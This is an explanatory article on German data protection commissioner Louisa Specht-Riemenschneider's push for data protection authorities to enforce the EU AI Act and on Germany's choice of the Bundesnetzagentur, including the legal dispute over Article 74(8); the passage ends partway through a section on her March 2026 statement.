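# Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider on data protection authorities and the enforcement of the EU AI Act

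## The two laws, the German authorities and her office

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider is a German law professor who served as Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information from September 2024 to the end of September 2026. BfDI is the German abbreviation for both the commissioner and the authority the commissioner heads. While she was in office, Germany had to decide which public body would enforce the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. She wanted enforcement to go to the data protection authorities, the independent bodies that already enforced the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In July 2026 Germany passed the KI-MIG, an act that gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms, energy, post and rail.

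### A product law and a data law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The next level down covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used to sort CVs, score exams, decide on credit or identify people remotely by their faces. Most other systems face light duties or none.

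High-risk systems may be sold, but they must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The company that sells one, called the provider, has to manage the system's risks, train and test it on data of adequate quality, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. Organisations that use the system, called deployers, have fewer duties.

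The EU regulates toys and lifts much as it regulates AI systems, with requirements before sale and inspections afterwards. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, a chapter of a legal commentary, explain that Article 74(1) treats every AI system within the AI Act's scope as a "product" for enforcement, which rules out the argument that software is not a product. They also cite the legal scholar Lilian Edwards's concern that authorities used to product safety might take an oversimplified view of how AI systems work.

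The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which means almost anything one can do with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it. It does not mention artificial intelligence. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", whoever decides why and how the data is processed. A controller needs a legal ground for the processing, must tell people what it does with their data, and must respect their rights to see the data, correct it and in some cases have it erased.

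One system, such as software that sorts job applications, can easily fall under both laws. Most of the AI Act's requirements for this software apply to the vendor, who must use good enough training data and make sure a recruiter can understand and overrule the output. Most of the GDPR's requirements apply to the employer who runs applicants' data through the tool. The employer needs a legal ground, must inform the applicants, and may let the software reject people by itself only in narrow cases. An employer could break data protection law even with a tool that passed every product test, for example by feeding it applicants' private social media posts. Other systems fall under only one of the laws. A control system in a power grid can be high-risk under the AI Act without using any personal data, and the GDPR covers an ordinary customer database even if it contains no AI.

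EU lawmakers kept both laws in force side by side, and they confirmed this when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two special rules. Article 4a lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. Anyone who inspects such a bias test will need to know both laws. Article 59 covers the reuse of personal data in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a company tests a new system while settling legal questions with the authority.

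### What a market surveillance authority does

Market surveillance is the part of product law that deals with goods already on sale or in use. For AI systems, it is based on a general EU regulation from 2019, and the AI Act adds some powers. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, an authority can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation and data sets, request corrections and impose penalties. Any person or company may complain to it. Under Article 74(13), as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou reproduce it, the authority can get access to source code only if it shows that it needs the code to judge whether the system conforms, and that tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

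A country may have several of these authorities, and in practice the Act pushes countries toward having more than one. By default, the authority that already checks medical devices supervises the AI in them, and the financial supervisor oversees AI that a bank uses directly in its financial services. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Since the July 2026 amendments, it alone also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, along with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the rest, including systems that police and border authorities provide themselves.

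Article 70 requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments. If a state has several market surveillance authorities, one must act as the single point of contact. The authorities must work independently and impartially, and the state must give them enough money and staff. Their staff must have expertise in personal data protection and fundamental rights as well as AI technology.

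The deadline for all this was 2 August 2025, and Germany and many other member states missed it. One undated version of the European Commission's list shows a point of contact for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them still provisional, and the German entry is blank. A blank entry does not prove that a state had named no authority, because the list covers only the points of contact. Of the eight, Luxembourg provisionally chose its data protection authority, while Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose communications regulators, which are closer in type to the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that misses the deadline.

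### When the high-risk duties apply

The AI Act takes effect in stages. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the rules already in application. Germany's act therefore came nearly a year after the deadline for naming authorities, but just before enforcement began.

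The duties for high-risk systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, were also due to begin on 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Union's lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission ordered the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The bodies missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Germany was one of the countries where the authorities were late.

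A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This matters a good deal for police and border control, where the users are nearly always public authorities.

### The wording of Article 74(8)

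For most high-risk uses a state is fairly free in its choice of authority. Article 74(8) narrows the choice for a group of uses in which the state has particular power over individuals. The group consists of

- AI systems for law enforcement (point 6 of Annex III);
- AI systems for migration, asylum and border control (point 7);
- AI systems for the administration of justice and democratic processes, which include elections (point 8);
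- biometric systems such as remote facial recognition (point 1), in so far as they serve law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy.

For these, a member state can name the data protection authorities that are competent under the GDPR or under the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Or it can name "any other authority", if it designates that authority under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the directive. Under the same paragraph, market surveillance must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

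Those four articles set the requirements for an independent data protection authority. It must act with complete independence and take instructions from nobody. It must have its own staff and a separate public budget. Its members are appointed through a transparent procedure, serve for at least four years, and can be dismissed early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. This standard is more detailed than the one Article 70 sets for market surveillance authorities in general, and an ordinary government agency under a ministry would have trouble meeting it without structural changes.

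The wording gives neither option priority. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou nonetheless read it as making the designation of data protection authorities mandatory for these systems, which leaves little room for the second option. By their account, the Commission's 2021 proposal would have allowed states to choose the bodies that already supervised police or immigration authorities. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, criticised the limited role this left for its members, and Parliament and Council removed the option. The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 74, so Germany's later dispute over the paragraph concerned the 2024 text.

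Outside this group, Article 74 gives national data protection authorities no role. They have to rely on Article 77, which covers every public body that enforces fundamental rights. Since the amendments, such a body asks the market surveillance authority for the documents it needs, and the authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. The two bodies must cooperate. The data protection authorities keep all their powers under the GDPR, including the power to question a company directly. Every member state must have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, and the data protection authorities must take part wherever a system in the sandbox processes personal data.

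### Data protection supervision in Germany

Federal and state authorities share the enforcement of data protection law in Germany. The BfDI oversees federal ministries and agencies, including the Federal Police, and companies insofar as they provide telecoms or postal services. State authorities do most of the rest. Each of the sixteen states has one authority, except Bavaria, which has one for public bodies and another for companies, so there are eighteen authorities including the BfDI. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, deals with the authority of Hesse. Each state's authority also oversees that state's police.

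The BfDI is the best-known data protection office in the country, with 386 employees according to heise online's *BfDI*, a report on its work in 2025. But if Germany had simply extended the existing division to the AI Act, most companies selling or using AI would have answered to a state authority rather than to her.

The eighteen authorities coordinate in the Data Protection Conference (DSK), whose resolutions do not legally bind its members. They do not always agree, especially about their own powers. Dachwitz (2026), in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*, an article for the news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the federal government wants to move the supervision of business to the BfDI, and that the states and their data protection authorities reject this. Specht-Riemenschneider's successor, Moritz Hennemann, called the plan expedient, provided that his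 office grows to match, and Dachwitz notes that this continues her position. Demands from the DSK, a state authority and the BfDI can therefore differ, even when all are made in the name of "the data protection authorities".

### Specht-Riemenschneider's career and election

Specht-Riemenschneider came to the office from academic law. According to her official biography, the BfDI's *Prof. Dr. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider*, she studied in Bremen, qualified as a professor in Freiburg and taught in Cologne and Passau before taking a chair in Bonn that covered civil law, data protection and artificial intelligence. She also chaired the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs until the end of April 2024 (SVRV, 2024). The Bundestag elected her on 16 May 2024. She belonged to no party and was the governing coalition's only candidate, as heise online's *Data Protection* reported that day. She served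 just over two years of her five-year term. She announced her withdrawal on 17 March 2026, according to *Bundestag wählt neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (Hausding, 2026), and stayed on until 30 September, as MLex's *Hennemann elected as Germany's new data protection commissioner* (2026) had said she would. On 3 September 2024, the day she took office, she promised in a press release to show clear red lines and to offer "constructive solutions" below them (BfDI, 2024). She told journalists in Berlin that she did not want to be only a naysayer, and asked lawmakers to involve her office early, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health*. She named AI as one of her three priorities and said the same day that the federal and state data protection authorities should supervise it.

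## The case for data protection authorities as AI supervisors, 2024 to mid-2025

Specht-Riemenschneider argued in September 2024 that the data protection authorities should supervise AI. In a BfDI press release, she called them "the only authorities that are completely independent and already have the necessary AI experts". According to heise online, she added at her press conference that the AI Act requires such independence and that the arrangement would be comparatively cheap. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, had already backed the Bundesnetzagentur for the role in May, in an interview with the computer magazine c't.

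Specht-Riemenschneider's strongest argument was that data protection authorities are independent, while her argument about cost was the weakest. But her side had the most trouble with objections about the federal structure of data protection supervision and the authorities' duty to protect one particular right.

### What she took over from others

*Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, a study by Martini and Botta (2024) for the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation, mentions that the BfDI had already argued for this in its annual report for 2023, when her predecessor, Ulrich Kelber, held the office.

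The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) followed on 3 May 2024 with a position paper, *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2024). The DSK argued that its members would have to examine most AI systems anyway, because the GDPR still applies wherever a system processes personal data. If they enforced the AI Act too, companies, public bodies and citizens would normally deal with one authority for both laws. The DSK also pointed to its members' expertise, their independence and their existing procedures for reaching common positions. In a press release on 8 May, the DSK (2024) summed this up as advice and supervision from a single source.

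Under the position paper, the BfDI would supervise AI systems offered nationwide as products and represent Germany on the European AI Board, the committee of member states. The state authorities would supervise companies and public bodies in their state that use AI or develop it for internal purposes. Other regulators could keep responsibility for cars, finance and critical infrastructure. The DSK conceded that the AI Act is essentially product regulation. It also asked for additional resources.

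The DSK overstated its case when it wrote that data protection authorities already were the market surveillance authorities for the Article 74(8) systems, because a member state may name another, equally independent authority instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDSA in German) mentioned this alternative two months later in its *Erklärung 3/2024 zur Rolle der Datenschutzbehörden* (2024), but recommended data protection authorities for these systems. For the other high-risk uses in Annex III, except those in finance, it asked member states only to consider data protection authorities, especially in sectors where AI affects people's personal data. It also wanted the data protection authorities to serve as the single point of contact.

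Specht-Riemenschneider claimed AI supervision as a whole, which was more than the Board had asked for. She also went further than the DSK, which had said that its members were qualified, by saying that nobody else was. She called the solution cheap, whereas both the DSK and the Board had said it would need more money. But her remarks that day were far less specific than the DSK's paper. She did not say how the federal and state authorities would share the work, or which sectors would stay with other regulators.

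Outside the Article 74(8) group, the case for data protection authorities as AI supervisors was a matter of policy, as the Commission had confirmed to the Bundestag in May in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024).

### Expertise

Her office had practical experience with AI. According to the BfDI's *33. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2025), its annual report for 2024, the office set up a separate AI unit in mid-2024, shortly before she arrived. A project group drawn from many departments wrote an audit catalogue for AI applications. An inspector starts with a general profile of the system (who is responsible for it, its purpose, whom it affects and how it works) and then picks modules on topics such as the legal basis, discrimination, transparency or security. The office had already used the catalogue in several areas.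 It had also worked on the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT task force and prompted two expert reports for the Board, one on people's data rights in AI systems and one on bias.

Nearly all of this is expertise in how AI processes personal data, whereas a market surveillance authority checks whether a product meets technical requirements. At the Bundestag digital committee's hearing on the AI Act on 15 May 2024, Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, described the Act as primarily a product safety law (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). She also said that AI is a "sociotechnical" product, so the new authority would need people who understand fundamental rights as well as IT specialists.

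Martini and Botta rated four existing federal authorities on five criteria. "Notification" in the last row refers to the work of a notifying authority.

| | Federal Cartel Office | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | BfDI | Bundesnetzagentur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Experience in promoting innovation | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Tasks across many sectors | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
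| Experience with product safety | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Experience with notification | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The BfDI and the Bundesnetzagentur differ on only two criteria. The BfDI is ahead on independence, and the Bundesnetzagentur is ahead on product safety because it already acts as market surveillance authority for radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility. Martini and Botta did not think the gap in the BfDI's experience was disqualifying. They wrote that market surveillance would be new to the office but not fundamentally unfamiliar, and that AI is at its core data processing.

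The data protection side could have objected to the table's criteria, which include product safety but not data protection or fundamental rights, although Article 70 requires expertise in all three. With a row for either, the BfDI would probably have come out ahead. Still, the claim to have the "necessary" experts was too strong, because either authority would have had to hire people for the half of the job it did not know.

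### Independence

Martini and Botta rule out the Federal Cartel Office and the BSI because ministries supervise both. The Bundesnetzagentur is a harder case. It falls under the economics ministry, but EU energy law requires that it can act free of political influence. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires complete independence for the part of the agency that coordinates the supervision of online platforms.

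The AI Act leaves room for argument about how independent its supervisory authorities must be. Article 70 requires only that they act independently, and a recital uses the word "complete" only for the supervision of biometric systems. Martini and Botta conclude that every AI Act authority must nevertheless be completely independent, because the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly read "independence", even without the word "complete", as freedom from all outside instructions. They concede that the opposite view is defensible. Specht-Riemenschneider's argument applied to all AI supervision if they are right, but otherwise it applied with full force only to the Article 74(8) systems, for which the Act spells out the standard.

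Even on the strict reading, a legislature can make another authority independent. Martini and Botta recommended the Bundesnetzagentur and called strengthening its independence essential. So "the only authorities" fairly described the candidates in 2024, but it did not show that Germany had to choose them. The BfDI could offer independence without any reform, which had some value with a deadline a year away.

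### Cost

Heise online's report gives no figure for the remark about cost, and the DSK gave none either. The DSK argued that a second set of authorities would duplicate structures and create more bureaucracy. Martini and Botta similarly argued that a new agency might cost taxpayers more and could be preoccupied with internal matters during the important early phase. Their argument supports using any existing authority, including the Bundesnetzagentur.

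EDSA said that the data protection authorities' existing skills might make the new tasks easier, but that member states would still have to provide more staff and money. Martini and Botta noted continuing criticism that the German authorities were short of resources even for their existing work.

Neither Specht-Riemenschneider nor the DSK argued in these statements that a separate AI authority would have to hire data protection expertise that already exists elsewhere, and then spend time coordinating with the people who have it. This more modest argument would have been easier to defend. But training data protection authorities in product testing, possibly in all sixteen states, would also cost money, and without figures nobody could say which option was cheaper.

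### The federal problem

The main objection in Martini and Botta's study was that the BfDI does not supervise most companies under data protection law. If the BfDI enforced the AI Act, it would inspect, for example, a Stuttgart company's software for sorting job applications, while the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg would continue to check how the company handles personal data. The company would still face two authorities, which would remove the apparent advantage of choosing the BfDI.

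The DSK's plan partly addresses this by giving the states a share of the work. An employer in Stuttgart that used the software would deal with the state authority under both laws. But the seller would not, because the DSK wanted the BfDI to supervise products offered nationwide. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on sellers, so the companies with the most duties would not have had the promised single source.

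Giving the states a larger role would also have made supervision more fragmented. Martini and Botta mention that many people see the enforcement of the GDPR by eighteen authorities as a warning, since each can interpret the same law differently. They considered a division of labour within the DSK conceivable, provided that it did not seriously weaken enforcement. At the Bundestag hearing, Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startup Association warned that fragmented supervision would mean longer procedures and perhaps unclear decisions. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, suggested in his written evidence that the states could help with innovation and advice, for example through local contact points for companies. This would have kept some of the local advice that the state authorities valued without giving them enforcement powers.

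Germany's federal structure strengthened the case for data protection authorities as supervisors of AI used by public bodies. Martini and Botta explain that ordinary federal legislation cannot put a federal agency in charge of how state and local authorities use AI. That would require a treaty between the federation and the states or a change to the constitution. Without either, the states have to supervise their own authorities, and Martini and Botta name the state data protection commissioners as suitable for the task.

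By April 2025, the incoming coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD wanted to centralise the data protection supervision of business at the BfDI, and Specht-Riemenschneider said she was prepared to take it on, according to heise online's *Data protection officer prepared for data use mandate and economic oversight*. She could then have answered Martini and Botta that the Stuttgart company would have one authority for both laws. But this answer would have divided the data protection authorities. In September 2024 she had argued that the state authorities should supervise AI too, and now Tobias Keber, the commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, called the coalition's plan "the wrong approach".

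### The duty to protect a right

Martini and Botta's other objection was that a data protection authority could face a conflict of interest if it also became a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. EU primary law charges data protection authorities with protecting one fundamental right, while a market surveillance authority must also promote innovation, among other things by running regulatory sandboxes. They preferred the Bundesnetzagentur partly because it has no such commitment to a single right.

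This could happen, for example, when a developer tests software for bias. The developer may need data on applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether the software treats them equally. A product inspector would want the test to be as thorough as possible, while a data protection inspector would want it to use as little of this data as possible.

The European Board's answer in principle was that the AI Act itself aims to protect fundamental rights, and that the two laws should complement each other. EU lawmakers had also made the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responsible for those institutions' AI. The recitals make clear that this does not bind member states, but it shows that lawmakers thought one body could do both jobs. Martini and Botta themselves observed that the BfDI already combines inspection with advice. When the government later raised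 a similar objection in its 2025 draft law, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, replied that excluding authorities because they protected fundamental rights showed a strange understanding of those rights (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2025).

Another possible reply is that splitting the two tasks leaves the conflict over the bias test for two authorities to settle between them, which can take longer and may end in contradictory orders. The objection is stronger where no personal data is involved, as with AI that controls a power grid, because a data protection authority has no special knowledge to offer there. Critics could reasonably ask why it should be in charge of such systems.

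### The annual report and the congress speech

The governing coalition broke up before passing an implementing law. In January 2025 the Bavarian data protection authority for companies, BayLDA (2025), noted that responsibilities could not be settled at the federal level until the next legislative period. The question was still legally open when Specht-Riemenschneider presented her annual report in April.

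The report nevertheless reads as if the main decision had been made. Writing in the first person, she describes as unresolved only how the data protection authorities would be involved in the supervisory work of the Bundesnetzagentur. She does not repeat the demand that they should take over AI supervision. Her requests in the BfDI's report are addressed to the legislature, and they are narrower:

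- It should decide on the supervisory structure soon and make the best possible use of her office's expertise.
- It should make clear that data protection authorities interpret the data protection rules inside the AI Act. She named Article 59, on personal data in sandboxes, and Article 10(5), which then contained the rule on using sensitive data to correct bias.
- It should provide for their involvement whenever a market surveillance case turns on personal data, so that the authorities cannot reach contradictory decisions.

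She added that only data protection authorities may judge whether the processing of personal data is lawful. The requests would make sense whichever body supervised AI, and they already contained much of what she proposed a year later. At the presentation she said she saw no intention in the coalition agreement to extend her powers to the AI Act, heise online reported. This may explain why she asked for so much less than in September.

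In a keynote speech at the 26th Data Protection Congress in Berlin that spring, however, she again said it was important for the data protection authorities to supervise AI, according to heise online. She also wanted the new ministers to set a clear direction for digital policy. Meanwhile, her office had started a sandbox of its own, called "Regulab", in which developers were to test AI systems under its supervision before releasing them.

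## The draft law naming the Bundesnetzagentur and her response, 2025 to March 2026

Germany had not named its AI Act authorities when the deadline passed on 2 August 2025. The digital ministry (BMDS) was working on an implementing law, and netzpolitik.org published an early version. The ministry then sent its draft, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), dated 11 September, to the states and to associations for comment. The federal government (Bundesregierung) revised the draft and sent it to the Bundestag on 9 March 2026 as paper 21/4594, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

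Both versions made the Bundesnetzagentur the default authority. According to heise online's *AI regulation*, the previous government had already intended to give the agency most of the enforcement work. But the ministry now wanted it to oversee the Article 74(8) systems too, meaning AI for policing, border control, justice and elections, which set off the dispute with the data protection authorities.

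### Who would supervise what

| AI systems | Ministry draft, September 2025 | Government bill, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products under existing EU safety laws | Authorities that already check those products | The same |
| AI directly tied to regulated financial activity | Mainly the financial supervisor, BaFin | The same |
| Article 74(8) systems | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | The same, except for state and local public bodies |
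| Systems of state and local public bodies | Bundesnetzagentur or its chamber | Authorities named under state law |
| Media companies' AI for journalism or advertising | No separate rule | Authorities named under state law |
| Everything else | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur |

"Everything else" includes software for hiring and exams. The Bundesnetzagentur would also run a regulatory sandbox, receive complaints and host a centre that provides AI expertise to the other authorities. The government estimated that the agency would need 43 additional posts and about €13.5 million a year until 2028. It estimated about €1 million a year for the BfDI, whose expertise the agency was supposed to draw on.

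The bill also has a special rule for federal tax authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur may investigate one that it believes has broken the AI Act, but it needs the finance ministry's agreement before taking enforcement measures. If the two do not agree in time, the case passes to the ministry. The Bundesregierung noted that the ministry would then have to act independently and impartially, as Article 70 requires. That would be difficult because the ministry is the tax authorities' superior.

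### The independent chamber

The ministry called the new body the Unabhängige KI-Marktüberwachungskammer, or UKIM. Its members are the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, who chairs it, and the agency's two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority. The chamber has a secretariat and can use the agency's staff and equipment. It may neither seek nor accept instructions, and it reports to the Bundestag once a year.

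The new chamber would be modelled on the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide cases under other laws. It would handle the whole procedure, so it could open a case on its own initiative. But it would not review individual uses of remote biometric identification that courts can already review. If the police used facial recognition to look for a suspect, the chamber would check whether they had documented the search, but not whether the search was lawful.

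The government considered making the whole Bundesnetzagentur independent, or creating an independent department within it, to ensure independent supervision. It chose the chamber after weighing "legal requirements" against "practical feasibility". Only the chamber would be completely independent, which fell short of what Martini and Botta had called for.

### The government's reasons

The ministry and later the government explained in almost the same words why the BfDI should not supervise the Article 74(8) systems. They argued that splitting the work would make it unclear who was responsible, and that companies and public bodies would have to deal with different authorities. They said the authorities might also interpret the AI Act differently, because data protection authorities focus "primarily" on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation, whereas the Act's main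 aims are uniform market rules and legal certainty. They added that AI specialists are scarce and several authorities would compete for them.

Two of these reasons are less convincing because the bill divides supervision among several authorities. Product safety authorities, BaFin and bodies named by the states all have a share, and each needs AI specialists and could interpret the Act differently. The government's remedy was the expert centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which is supposed to help these authorities with difficult cases and work towards common answers to legal questions. The centre could have done the same for the BfDI.

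The argument about product regulation is stronger, and Martini and Botta had also made it. But Article 74(8) is about independence, and they had rated the BfDI higher on that. The products the agency has experience with, such as radio equipment, are also quite different from software that assesses asylum applications.

The government also said it wanted to use existing structures wherever possible to spare companies a second authority, which was why the draft assigned banks to BaFin. In its opinion on the draft, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the DSK used the same principle to argue against the ministry. It said that data protection authorities already supervise police systems under the Law Enforcement Directive and would continue to do so, so adding the Bundesnetzagentur would mean that two authorities examined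 the same system.

In one passage of its draft, the BMDS wrote that supervisory structures did not yet exist in areas such as law enforcement and migration. In the corresponding passage of the bill, the government wrote only that it could not draw on existing structures there. This wording is more accurate, but it does not explain why the government could not use them.

The Startup Association supported the ministry. Its chair, Verena Pausder, told heise online that Germany needed strong, centralised market supervision rather than "a federal confusion of competencies", and called the 17 state authorities' position small-minded. The argument for centralisation is a serious one for companies that sell hiring software across Germany, and Martini and Botta had made a similar one. It is weaker for Article 74(8) systems, whose users are mostly public authorities. It is also not an argument against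 the BfDI, which is a single federal authority like the Bundesnetzagentur.

### Had EU law already decided?

On 4 September 2025, a week before the date on the ministry's draft, the state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) protested in a joint press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025). They no longer asked for AI supervision as a whole. They wrote that market surveillance need not lie entirely with them, nor all powers with the Bundesnetzagentur, but held that the AI Act had already assigned them supervision of the Article 74(8) systems. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, said the German legislature was therefore not free to decide the matter.

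However, Article 74(8) also lets a member state name "any other authority" that meets the Law Enforcement Directive's conditions of independence. According to heise online, the state authorities answered that lawmakers had added this option only to accommodate arrangements in other countries, such as those for supervising data processing by police and courts.

The DSK explained this in more detail on 10 October. In its view, the option lets a country where a separate, completely independent authority already enforces the Law Enforcement Directive use that authority's experience by giving it the AI task too. In Germany, the ordinary data protection authorities enforce the directive, so the country would have no use for the option.

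The DSK relied mainly on recital 159 of the AI Act. Under that recital, market surveillance authorities for these systems must be able to act with complete independence, and limits on their access to sensitive operational data should not affect the powers the Law Enforcement Directive gives them. The DSK inferred that the authorities must already have such powers, and in Germany only the data protection authorities do. It also said that during the negotiations over the AI Act, lawmakers could agree to let the police use real-time facial recognition in exceptional cases only if suitable supervision was guaranteed.

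The DSK did not address a problem with this reading. Article 74(8) already names every data protection authority competent under the directive, including a separate one for the police, so "any other authority" would add nothing if it covered only such authorities. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to an authority that does not yet supervise data protection but meets the same standard of independence.

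The recital does not solve this problem, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot remove an option that the article grants. The recital's sentence about existing powers also makes sense as a safeguard that lets data protection authorities keep those powers if their country chooses them for the new task. The next sentence mentions "national data protection authorities" separately, which suggests that the drafters did not assume they would always be the market surveillance authorities.

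The European Data Protection Board had read the paragraph less strictly in 2024, when it acknowledged the alternative. Even the DSK began its October opinion by complaining that the ministry had wrongly declined to use the "possibility" of naming data protection authorities. This complaint implies that Germany had a choice, which fits badly with the claim that it had none. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou support the stricter reading, but the drafting history they describe shows mainly that lawmakers wanted independent supervision, not that they wanted only data protection authorities to provide it.

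The European Commission's list of national contact points shows that Germany was not alone in preferring an agency like the Bundesnetzagentur for the general role. But a state may name a different authority for police and border systems, and the list does not show who supervises those, so the choices of other member states do not settle the question either.

On balance, the state authorities claimed too much in September. Germany could name another authority for these systems if that authority met the conditions in the directive.

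### Does the chamber meet the conditions?

The Bundesregierung first had to show that the chamber was an "authority", since it is part of an agency. It argued that the term should be read broadly, and that the chamber can be part of an existing institution as long as nobody can instruct or supervise the chamber. This is plausible, because the directive is mainly about who can influence the decision-makers and less about where an authority sits within an organisation.

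The ban on instructions and the appointment procedure are both clear enough, the latter at least on paper. The Federal President appoints the agency's president and vice-presidents, as the directive allows a head of state to do. The law governing the agency also has rules on their terms of office, reappointment and incompatible activities.

The directive calls for the authority to have its own staff and a separate budget, and it is more doubtful whether the chamber meets these requirements. The chamber borrows its staff from the Bundesnetzagentur. They answer only to the chamber's members "during their activity" for it, so an official could work for the chamber on one case and for the ordinary agency on the next. The clause on the chamber provides for no separate budget. The government's cost summary gave a single total for the whole agency, with the additional money to come from the digital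 ministry's budget.

All three members run an agency that is otherwise subject to ministerial supervision, and the bill expressly mentions the part that the digital ministry supervises. When they decide about the Federal Police's facial recognition software, they must ignore the wishes of a government whose goodwill the rest of their agency depends on. The existing ruling chambers show that an agency can separate such roles to some extent, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets independence strictly.

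The chamber could therefore fail the test even though Germany was free to create one. A separate budget, permanent staff and members with no other job in the agency would have met most of these objections. But they would also have made the chamber more like a new authority, weakening the government's argument that it was saving resources.

### The police and schools of the states

The data protection authorities had more success with an objection under German constitutional law. Under the September draft, the Bundesnetzagentur and its chamber would also have supervised AI used by state authorities. The DSK called this a clear breach of the constitution. The ministry had based the law on the federal power to regulate the economy, but a state police force that develops software for its own use does not take part in a market, and neither does a state school that uses AI to mark exams. Policing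 and schools are matters for the states. To judge whether a state's police may use facial recognition, the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to examine that state's police law in detail.

The government accepted the result. A federal authority may not supervise AI systems that state and local public bodies provide or use, so the bill leaves them to authorities named under state law. Martini and Botta had pointed out this limit in 2024. For Article 74(8) systems, the states must also observe the directive's conditions of independence, which their data protection authorities already meet. The bill therefore leaves each state free to give its data protection authority the role that the federal government refused the BfDI.

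This matters because the states do most of the policing in Germany. The chamber would oversee only companies and federal bodies such as the Federal Police. As the bill is worded, a company that sold facial recognition software to the Bavarian police would answer to the chamber, while an authority named by Bavaria would check how the police used the software. The government had given this kind of split as a reason for not involving the BfDI.

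### The protest and the DSK's opinion

Specht-Riemenschneider did not join the state authorities' protest, and a spokesperson for her office could not immediately tell heise online why. The press release was a statement by the state authorities, so her absence does not prove that she disagreed with it. But a year earlier she had claimed AI supervision for the federal and state data protection authorities together, and the state authorities were now defending part of that claim.

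Her position on the DSK's opinion of 10 October is harder to determine. The opinion went further than her annual report that April by demanding that the legislature give oversight of the Article 74(8) systems to the federal and state data protection authorities, and that these authorities' decisions on data protection law bind the Bundesnetzagentur. It was issued in the name of the whole conference, which includes her office, but does not list who voted for it.

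The minutes do not show whether Specht-Riemenschneider supported the opinion, opposed it or abstained. All members were represented on 17 September, but the DSK (2025) recorded only that its working group on AI would prepare a draft by early October. At its December meeting, the DSK (2025) took note of a list of the votes it had held in writing during the year, but the minutes do not reproduce the list. Her support cannot be assumed, because members do not need to be unanimous. At the same meeting, they passed a resolution on AI and GDPR reform by 16 votes to none, with one abstention. It would therefore be wrong to quote the opinion's demands as hers.

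### Her statement of 20 March 2026

The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on the bill on 23 March 2026. Specht-Riemenschneider had submitted a written statement three days earlier, the BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026). She criticised the government's reasons for choosing the Bundesnetzagentur in only one paragraph of the statement.

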